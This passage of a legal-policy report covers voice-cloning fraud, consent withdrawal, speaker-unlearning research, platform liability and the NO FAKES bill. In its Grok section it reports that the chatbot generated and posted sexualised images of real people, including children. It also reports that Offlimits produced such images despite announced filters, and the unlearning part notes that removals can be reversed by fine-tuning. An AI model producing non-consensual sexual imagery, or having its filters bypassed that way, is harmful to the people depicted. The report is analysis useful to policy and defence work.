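| All complaints | $20.9 billion | Nothing |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million | Cloning is mixed with AI-written messages, fake videos and other uses |
| Investment fraud that mentions AI | $632 million | Includes schemes with fake celebrity voices and videos |
| Distress scams with a cloned relative's voice | More than $5 million | The only separate figure |

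Calls that imitate a relative's voice, the use of cloning politicians mention most often, thus account for about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. Other categories also include some scams that use clones. For example, if a criminal followed a fake email from a chief executive with a call in the executive's voice, the FBI would count the loss as business email compromise.

These numbers depend on what victims noticed, because the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI. A mother who believes she spoke to her daughter may never suspect a clone, and another parent may blame AI when the voice was an accomplice sobbing on a bad line. No one checks either account against a recording.

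In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 adults, respondents said that 12% of the scams in their households had involved AI or a deepfake. Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. Part of the gap is probably because Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI counted people who raised it themselves. Gallup's respondents were also often guessing.

Victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 13% of the scams in the survey. If that rate applied to cloned-relative calls, the $5 million would become about $38 million. This correction is crude, because victims report large losses more often than small ones. Even $38 million would be a small part of American fraud, which Gallup estimated at $68 billion.

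Hassan cites a 2024 prediction by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud by 2027. That is about 45 times the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. No official count is good enough to show how much of the difference is unreported crime and how much is exaggeration.

### The Biden robocalls in court

Within weeks, the authorities knew who had made the New Hampshire robocalls, partly because the magician Paul Carpenter told NBC News that Steven Kramer had paid him for the audio. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and the penalties that followed had little to do with the cloning.

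The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for making calls that displayed a false number, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom paid its $1 million to settle a claim that it had failed to apply the rules on verifying callers' numbers. Kramer could have incurred the same fine if he had hired an impressionist or used a recording of his own voice.

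In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. They also said that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary and that the message never named him. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so it isn't known which argument persuaded this one.

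None of those arguments would matter if liability depended only on whether Biden had authorised the copy. Tennessee's ELVIS Act comes close to that standard, though a prankster could still argue that its satire exception covered him.

In February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, the Act forbids calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully.

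This rule also requires consent, but from the listener. If the podcast host licensed her voice to a mattress company, the company would still need permission from the people it called with an advertisement in that voice. If the host had never agreed to the clone, a listener who had agreed to automated calls from the company could not complain about that under the 1991 Act.

### What consent adds to fraud

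Suppose the stranger calls the host's mother in the host's voice, says "I'm in jail," and gets $5,000 for bail. A prosecutor can prove fraud without showing how he produced the voice. If the host had lent him her voice for the scam, she would probably be his accomplice.

Courts already punish such calls. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who was sentenced to four to eight years in prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families in a scheme of this kind. The victims said he had used AI to imitate their relatives.

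A separate offence of cloning without consent might help a little. Police who found clones of 200 people on a laptop could act before anyone lost money. The host would also have a claim of her own, whereas fraud law mainly treats her mother as the victim. But $5,000 in damages under BIPA is unlikely to deter a man who is willing to risk eight years in prison, and she could sue him only if she found him.

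Consent checks at cloning services probably do more good than the threat of a lawsuit over consent. They slow down opportunists, and a service that verifies identity has a record to give the police. They are likely to have little effect on organised groups as long as capable models are free to download. They also burden honest users, so strict checks make the most sense for products that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio.

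### Where lack of consent is the crime

The subject's consent matters much more for sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The crime covers "digital forgeries", software-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

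Fraud law applies whether or not the subject consented, but a prosecutor under this Act must prove lack of consent, because publishing a sexual image of a willing adult is generally lawful. For a forgery of an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. Lack of consent is usually easy to prove, since the victim is the person in the picture and can testify.

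The first conviction came in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, along with cyberstalking and an offence involving sexual images of children. He could be prosecuted regardless of which software he used or whether it required him to tick a box confirming consent.

The Act covers only visual depictions. A former partner who used the podcast host's cloned voice to make an audio-only sexual recording would not violate it, even if the recording was convincing and he shared it widely.

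## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Suppose the podcast host lets a cloning service copy her voice for an audiobook and changes her mind two years later. If she can't withdraw her consent, she has to foresee every later use of her voice when she signs. The laws on biometric and personal data all set some limit on how long her consent lasts, but they work much better for a saved recording than for a trained model.

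### What the laws promise

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) contains no express right to withdraw a release. Under its destruction schedule, though, a service can't keep the host's embedding for more than three years after she last interacts with the service. She could argue that the service must delete the embedding sooner because its purpose for holding it ended when she withdrew, but the Act doesn't settle the point. A company also can't put off writing the schedule. In *Mora v. J&M Plating*, which the law firm Thompson Coburn (2022) describes, an Illinois appeals court reversed a trial judge who had found no time limit for adopting one.

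China's Personal Information Protection Law gives a person the right to withdraw consent, and the organisation must then delete their data. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful. If deletion is technically difficult, the organisation may keep the data but must stop doing anything with it except storing and protecting it. Under this exception, the organisation would have to stop running a trained model if the weights count as that person's personal information, since every use of the model uses the weights. If they don't count, the organisation could keep using the model unchanged.

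The Chinese Civil Code also lets either party end a likeness licence on reasonable notice if the contract sets no clear term. The person portrayed can end a fixed-term licence early for a legitimate reason, though she may have to compensate the other side. The same rules presumably apply to voices.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A person who withdraws consent can have her data erased, unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it. That exception matters because ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) bases model training on the company's "legitimate interests", and on consent only where the law requires it. Someone whose recordings a developer took from the web has given no consent to withdraw. She has to object instead, and the developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh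 her interests.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that a regulator could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model.

### The licence that users grant

Loevy & Loevy's clients object to terms of service that rule out withdrawal. According to the firm, ElevenLabs claims "perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide" rights to models derived from voice data, even after it deletes the recordings. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), dated three months before the suit, contain all four words. One licence covers a user's recordings, expressly including their voice, and a second covers the voice model made from them. The company explains in brackets that "irrevocable" means "this license cannot be withdrawn".

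The clauses on user content don't cover what happens after deletion, so that part is the lawyers' interpretation, though a fair one. A user can opt out of training, but the opt-out doesn't affect earlier uses of her recordings or "materials resulting from" them, which would include a model that ElevenLabs has already trained.

Other clauses favour the user. She can delete her voice model through her account and ask ElevenLabs to delete personal data where the law requires it. The company also promises not to sell her voice as a standalone product without her permission. It has separate terms for Europe.

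Under these terms, a stranger who uploads the host's voice warrants that he has the right to do so and grants a perpetual licence to it. The licence can't bind her because he doesn't own the voice. But the button that deletes the clone is in his account, so she has to use ElevenLabs's online form to request deletion.

The perpetual licence also fits badly with BIPA's three-year limit. ElevenLabs could say that it licenses the voice model and destroys the biometric data, but if the model consists of an embedding, the two are the same. In its privacy policy dated 24 November 2026, ElevenLabs promises not to keep data it generates about a voice for more than three years after the person's last interaction, unless the law requires or allows otherwise. Loevy & Loevy quoted an earlier version that counted from the end of the "relationship", whereas the new starting point matches BIPA's.

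### Why a trained model is harder to change than a file

A service can delete a reference sample easily because it knows where the file is stored. Deleting a saved clone is usually not much harder. The service keeps an entry that links the voice's name to its embedding, and once that entry is deleted, the model can't load the voice when a customer requests it. Copies held elsewhere can make withdrawal harder. Google's customers, for example, store their own voice cloning keys. Google can't delete those copies, so it would have to refuse a withdrawn key.

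Training leaves no such entry. Suppose an invented model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training clip moves it halfway towards that clip's value. The developer trains it on three clips in order:

| Clip | Value of the clip | Parameter after training with the host | Parameter after training without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 8 | 4 | 0 (clip left out) |
| Guest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Caller | 6 | 5 | 4 |

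The host's clip raised the parameter by 4. If the developer recorded that change and now subtracts it from the final value of 5, the result is 1. Without her clip, the parameter would have ended at 4. Subtraction gives the wrong value because each later adjustment depended on where her clip had left the parameter. A real model has many millions of parameters, which the developer adjusts over hundreds of thousands of steps.

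The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her recordings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, did this with VoiceBox, a speech model they had trained on 50,000 hours of audiobooks. They retrained it without ten randomly chosen speakers, then gave the new model a fresh three-second clip of each. Its clones scored 0.687 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 0.708 for the original model's. On the same measure, two real recordings of one person average 0.66, and recordings of different people average 0.09.

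Retraining without the ten speakers' data barely affected the model's ability to copy them, because a zero-shot model gets its information about a voice from the reference sample. The host may want her recordings removed from the model, or she may want the model to stop imitating her, and these need different remedies. Deletion rights mostly address the recordings, but the harm she fears probably comes from the imitation.

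### Training a model not to copy someone

Researchers call the second remedy speaker identity unlearning. Kim and colleagues' method uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher generates speech from a sentence without a reference sample, so the voice is random. The developer then trains the working model to produce that random-voice version whenever it receives a sample of a removed speaker, while still training it to copy everyone else. This took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

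The removal method worked well on the ten speakers. Even with fresh samples of their voices, the similarity between the copy and the real speaker fell to about that between two different people, and 25 listeners rated the resemblance at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. The model still copied people who sounded somewhat like the removed speakers. The method also worked on a person who had not been in the training data.

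*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied the same method to a different model, F5-TTS, with less success. It took 430 hours on two graphics processors, removed much less of the likeness and made other people's clones worse. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune this one carefully. Their method needs no retraining. It finds the direction in which the model's internal signals for a person differ from the average for 30 other speakers, and subtracts slightly more than the full component in that direction at selected points while the model generates speech.

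*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu et al., 2026) tested a third model, StyleTTS2, with 1, 15 and 100 people to remove. It trained the model to respond to samples of those people's voices in somebody else's voice, and penalised it for staying close to the original.

| Experiment | People removed | Similarity of their clones, before and after | Similarity of other people's clones, before and after |
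|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Lee and colleagues, same method on F5-TTS | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| Lee and colleagues, own method, speakers in the training data | 10 | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged |
| Lee and colleagues, own method, speakers not in the training data | 10 | 0.668 → 0.488 | Not affected by design |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 1 | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
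| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 15 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, strongest method | 100 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.78 |

The scores can be compared within each study but not between the studies, because the researchers measured similarity with different software. With 100 people removed, the scores for removed and permitted speakers largely overlapped. The plaintiffs suing ElevenLabs estimate that it trained on hundreds of thousands of speakers. People in the training data have the best claim to removal, but Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found that they were harder to remove than people who weren't in it.

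A simple filter was also tested, which compared each incoming sample with the removed speakers and substituted another voice if the match was close. At its standard setting it was useless, because it replaced permitted speakers' voices about as often as removed ones. A filter that always identified the speaker correctly worked well, but no service has one.

Requests to withdraw also arrive one at a time. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a new speaker with the earlier methods restored the model's ability to copy speakers already removed. A developer could prevent this by training on all the removed speakers again each time, but it would have to keep recordings of everyone who had asked it to delete them. The paper's alternative changes only the weights that matter most for the new speaker and avoids the directions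 of earlier changes. After five removals in a row, every removed speaker scored below 0.18. The method keeps no old recordings, but it does keep statistics computed from each person's speech. *ROVER*, on removing identities from generative models, describes similar conflicts between successive removals and warns that a removal can fail under deliberate attack.

Someone who has the weights can try to reverse a removal. When Kim and colleagues retrained their altered model on 15 minutes of speech from each removed speaker, similarity rose to 0.735, slightly above the original model's score, but the model became much worse at copying anyone else. One minute per speaker was not enough to restore the voices. The researchers consider this reassuring, since an attacker with 15 minutes of audio could build a clone with other software anyway. But a podcast host has published hours of audio, so the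 removal may not protect her from a determined person.

### Orders to destroy a model

If a company can't take a person out of a model, a court could order it to scrap the model. Loevy & Loevy want the plaintiffs' voiceprints destroyed. They also want ElevenLabs to destroy its voice models or retrain them without the unlawfully obtained data, and to identify the sources of its training recordings. BIPA lets a court grant an injunction or other relief it thinks appropriate, which is broad enough to include an order to scrap a model.

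The plaintiffs would first have to show that the models contain their voiceprints, a question no court has decided. A judge would then weigh the harm to them against the loss of products that many customers use. Retraining would require ElevenLabs to find every class member's recordings in its training data, and the retrained model could still copy Carol Marin's voice from a short clip. The remedy makes more sense as a way to stop a company from keeping the benefit of unlawful collection than as a way to protect her voice from imitation.

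The FTC has already ordered companies to delete algorithms developed from people's data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, is a closer parallel to voice cloning. Everalbum had used customers' photographs to develop face recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those pictures, the face embeddings it had made without express consent, and the models it had developed with users' photographs.

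Similar settlements followed with the diet company WW in 2022, over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. Also in 2023, Amazon paid $25 million over children's Alexa recordings that it had kept after parents asked it to delete them, and agreed not to use data covered by such requests to improve its products.

These cases show that a regulator can obtain the deletion of a model, but they are weak precedents for a contested lawsuit because most of the companies settled. The federal government has since become less willing to restrict AI developers through such orders. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that burdened AI innovation, and that December the agency set aside one against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order concerned fake reviews, not model deletion, so the decision to set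 it aside is only indirect evidence of how the FTC would treat a voice-cloning company.

A company may also delete the data and keep the model. In 2021, after paying $650 million to settle the *Patel* litigation, Facebook announced that it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, but it kept DeepFace, the software that had made the templates.

### Which withdrawals work now

The host can have a service delete her recordings, her saved clone and any embedding it holds, and can opt out of future training. Services can already do all of this, so a law requiring it would not be difficult to comply with.

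A person who withdraws consent can also ask a service to block new clones of her. The service would have to keep her embedding to do this, as with ElevenLabs' list of blocked public figures, and in Illinois it would need her written release. If she had no contact with the service for three years, it would have to destroy the embedding and the block would lapse. The service could prevent this by asking her each year to renew the block, since her reply would count as a new interaction.

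Removing the influence of a person's recordings from an existing model generally means retraining it, and no developer is likely to do that for one person. Unlearning, which tries to remove that influence without full retraining, could supplement a block on generating the person's voice if only a few people withdraw consent and the company keeps the model on its own servers. It isn't ready for thousands of requests.

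Withdrawing consent has no effect on weights that a developer has already published. Consent to train an open model is therefore permanent in practice, and the developer should tell the speaker so before she signs.

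## Liability of platforms and toolmakers for clones made by users

A podcast host who finds a clone of her voice online may never learn who made it, but she can see which platform carries it and can sometimes work out whose software generated it. Both companies have more money than the person who made the clone. Unless one of them did something wrong itself, she has to rely on secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects the platform much better than it protects the toolmaker.

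### Platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a clip in which someone's cloned voice accuses a colleague of theft, the colleague can sue the user for defamation, but he can't sue the platform for carrying the clip, even if the platform ignored his complaints.

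Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so a platform can't use it as a defense to a copyright claim. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the right of publicity falls within this exception.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had copied its pictures. One claim concerned the models' publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit read Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims as covering only federal intellectual property, reasoning that state laws vary so much that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the uniform protection Congress intended. Since publicity rights come from state law, platforms sued in the Ninth Circuit's western states are immune from publicity claims over what their users post.

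The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A dating advertisement on Facebook had used a security camera photo of Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, taken in a New York convenience store. The majority found that the text of the exception does not limit it to federal law, and held that Pennsylvania's publicity statute protects a form of property. That statute covers only people whose identity has commercial value, so the ruling helps private people less than it helps newsreaders like Hepp.

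The classification can also depend on how a state wrote its law. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a federal judge in New York held that sections 50 and 51, which Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo, protect privacy rather than property, so Section 230 shielded online retailers that had displayed a model's picture.

*Hepp* follows the words of the exception more closely than *CCBill*, which is closer to the purpose of the Act. The Seventh Circuit has not clearly settled the point for Illinois, so the podcast host can't be sure that a platform would have to answer her publicity claim. A BIPA claim is different if the platform itself extracts her voiceprint from the clip, because the claim is then about the platform's own conduct rather than what a user posted.

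States also have trouble ordering platforms to police clones. California passed AB 2655 to target election deepfakes on large platforms. X, several content creators and a satire site challenged it, arguing that it treated platforms as publishers of their users' posts and chilled political speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, Judge John Mendez ruled for the challengers.

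### Whether the output belongs to the user

Section 230 covers only information that another party provided, and a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider itself. A cloning service generates new speech. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked, though not in a ruling, that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so lacks protection. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) described the matter as still unresolved by American courts in January 2026.

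The closest ruling, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns Facebook and Instagram advertisements that falsely showed well-known financial figures promoting trading groups. Victims of the investment fraud sued, alleging that Meta's own AI tools had generated some of the text and images for the scammers. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had supplied the offending content. In a March 2026 decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge held that the allegations were enough to defeat immunity at that stage, because Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements itself.

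The judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed, according to 43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The plaintiffs nevertheless lost, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Losing Section 230 immunity does not by itself make a company liable.

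Applied to voices, the reasoning in *Bouck* makes the outcome depend on which part of a clip is unlawful. If the user makes the cloned host say something defamatory, the unlawful part is the words, which he typed. If the host sues because someone copied her voice without permission, it is the sound, which the model generated. The service could answer that the voice came from the user too, since he uploaded the sample. That answer is weaker when the service provides the voice itself, as Lovo did with "Kyle Snow", because the user supplies only a script.

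A toolmaker might instead defend the output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, in a Florida case about a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The argument also sits uneasily with a Section 230 defense, because a company that calls the output its own speech comes close to conceding that it created the content. The company can avoid this conflict by arguing that the speech is the user's and that a law against the tool burdens the user's rights.

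### The Grok cases

Courts have faced these questions most directly over Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In late 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users edit posted pictures with Grok. Users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, and Grok posted many of them on X, so the companies were both toolmaker and platform.

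Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, and that xAI left the results up despite her requests (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in California later that month. The same day, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it prevent such images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

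In March three Tennessee teenagers sued in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes their case as a possible test of Section 230. In November more plaintiffs alleged that Grok was directly responsible for creating naked images from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). A claim that Grok itself made the images avoids Section 230's immunity for what users post.

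The companies place the responsibility on users. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over sexual images of children, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes. A user who asks for such an image is at fault, but the company may also be liable, since two parties can be liable for the same harm.

So far, the rulings in the American damages suits have been about where to hear them. X's terms of service specify Texas courts, which is a problem for plaintiffs who have X accounts. The four plaintiffs in the class action want to stay in California, and one of them is not alleged to be an X user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. On 28 September, a federal judge refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In July, a judge in New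 York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit that appears to be St. Clair's, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

The District Court of Amsterdam granted an emergency order on 26 March 2026 at the request of Offlimits, a Dutch centre for online abuse. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that X and xAI pointed to filters that rejected certain requests. Offlimits produced screenshots of sexualised images it had made from a real person's photograph after the companies announced the new safeguards. The judges held that the companies had to prevent unlawful output even though third parties wrote the prompts.

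The Dutch court's order forbids Grok to undress people who live in the Netherlands without their "explicit permission" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images*, 2026). It also forbids X to offer Grok on its network while people can still use it for this. Each day of non-compliance costs €100,000, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. Grok also can't ask that person for consent, so allowing undressing only with consent amounts to banning the feature.

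Minnesota banned AI nudification tools by statute in May 2026. xAI sued nearly three months later, days before the law took effect. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law and noted that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The state can now fine companies that enable people to make nude images of real people, according to MPR News (*Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026).

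*Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Frank also thought prohibiting the tool was a direct response to the harm. The US Justice Department had supported xAI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law is not narrowly tailored, a test a court would apply if it found that the law restricts protected speech. Frank's order was preliminary, so he could still strike the law down.

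### Tools with a lawful use

Minnesota could ban nudification functions because few people want software that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent. Voice cloning has many legitimate uses, so a law on cloning tools has to distinguish those uses from abuse.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act imposes liability on anyone who makes available software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A downloadable model that a fan trained to sing as one particular star would fit that description. A general service such as ElevenLabs could reply that its main function is to produce speech, most of it in stock voices or with permission. The makers of the four products that accepted a ticked box as a consent check in the Consumer Reports test could argue the same. A product with a weak consent check may produce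 many unauthorised clones without that being its primary purpose.

The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury had awarded $1 billion, but the Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

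*Cox* does not bind courts hearing publicity claims, because it interprets federal copyright law and publicity rights come from state law. But state judges often borrow from copyright law when deciding secondary liability, and a cloning service would certainly cite the case. Under its reasoning, a service would not be liable merely for knowing that some users upload other people's voices.

*Cox* helps a toolmaker less if the toolmaker promotes the abuse. An advertisement that invites users to clone any celebrity would be evidence of inducement. Techdirt reports that Musk joined and promoted the trend for Grok's images, which is the kind of conduct an inducement claim requires. *Cox* also doesn't apply when a company commits the wrong itself, as Lovo allegedly did by selling clones of the actors.

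### What the NO FAKES bill would change

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would resolve much of this uncertainty by creating a federal right. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June 2026 would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It covers only replicas that are new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who keep using it publicly could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years after death.

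Under the bill, a living adult can license the right for at most ten years, and only in a signed document that describes the intended uses with reasonable precision. A perpetual licence like the one in ElevenLabs' terms would stop authorising new replicas after ten years, though recordings the licensee had already made could stay in circulation on the licence's terms. These limits apply only to contracts signed after the bill becomes law, and a union agreement that covers replicas can set different ones.

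A platform would be liable for a user's clip only after it had received a valid notice or a court order, or had wilfully avoided receiving one. The podcast host would have to identify herself, point to the clip and state in good faith that she had not authorised it and that no exception applied. The platform would then have to remove it as soon as was technically and practically feasible. Services that mainly carry users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier unique to that file. The bill imposes no other duty to search for clones.

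Everyone else, such as a radio station or the stranger himself, would be liable only if they had actual knowledge that the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided that knowledge.

The bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under it. That would resolve the conflict between *CCBill* and *Hepp* for federal claims but not for state ones.

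The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act added a counter-notice, which lets an uploader object to a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* sets out the steps. The uploader must sign a statement before a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. At least 14 days later, the platform may restore the clip unless the person who complained has sued. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, says the clip is restored if nobody sues, but the bill leaves that choice to the platform.

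**Toolmakers.** A company would be liable for a tool only if the tool met one of three conditions:

- It is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" individuals.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- The company, or somebody acting with it and with its knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

The company would also have to know that its product met one of the conditions. The maker of a tool that met none of them would have a safe harbour from liability for the replicas users published. ElevenLabs and Zyphra would almost certainly qualify, because their models copy whichever voice they are given. The safe harbour doesn't depend on a consent check, so a service that only asks users to tick a box confirming consent would get the same protection as one that compares voices. For the podcast host, this is the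 largest gap in the bill, and it may help explain why OpenAI supports the bill.

**Damages.** Someone who won would receive her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or these fixed sums if they were higher:

| Defendant | Fixed damages for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 per work |
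| Platform that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

These sums are several times the minimum under the publicity statutes in California and Illinois, so a private person would have more reason to sue. A plaintiff who won would also recover her legal fees from the defendant, and one who lost would pay the defendant's fees only if she had sued in bad faith.

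A person whose voice or likeness was cloned could also ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader. That would help because her claim most often fails when she cannot find out who the uploader is, though a platform that holds only a throwaway email address could tell her little.

The revised NO FAKES bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) says it would "largely preempt" the existing patchwork of state laws. This overstates the effect, because Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, including its rule on tools, as would the amended Illinois publicity act, which took effect one day before the cut-off. BIPA doesn't regulate replicas, so it should be unaffected. The bill would mainly restrict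 states that had not yet legislated, although they could still regulate sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

The bill's sponsors introduced this version on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. By late June the House committee had not taken up the House version. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). The bill can still pass by an ordinary vote.

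### Satire and over-removal

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act include record companies, film studios, actors' unions, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) presents the recording industry's case that the bill would protect everyone, not only celebrities, while letting platforms avoid litigation by removing clips promptly. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the example of a Baltimore school principal whose athletic director used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks about students and staff. Publicity law would not have helped the principal much, since nobody was selling anything. A federal right over replicas would have helped him, and it would have given him a quick way to get the recording removed.

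Critics object first to the bill's exceptions, a closed list that includes bona fide news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that courts have protected speech outside such categories. He also points out that the exception for satire and commentary applies only if the use is "consistent with the public interest", a condition the First Amendment does not impose. During the committee's debate, Senator Peter Welch said the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". An advertisement that isn't satire may still be exempt as criticism, so Welch's remark illustrates how easily a politician might overlook that exception.

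Cruz's example is less convincing. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) reports that he cited the AI campaign videos of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. The videos showed Pratt as Batman and Luke Skywalker, and he could authorise any replica of himself. The bill would matter only if they also showed other real people, such as his opponents, and even then he could rely on the exceptions for parody and commentary. On the Senate floor Cruz also mentioned the AI videos that President Trump shares and the satirical site The Onion. These are harder cases because their targets would not give permission.

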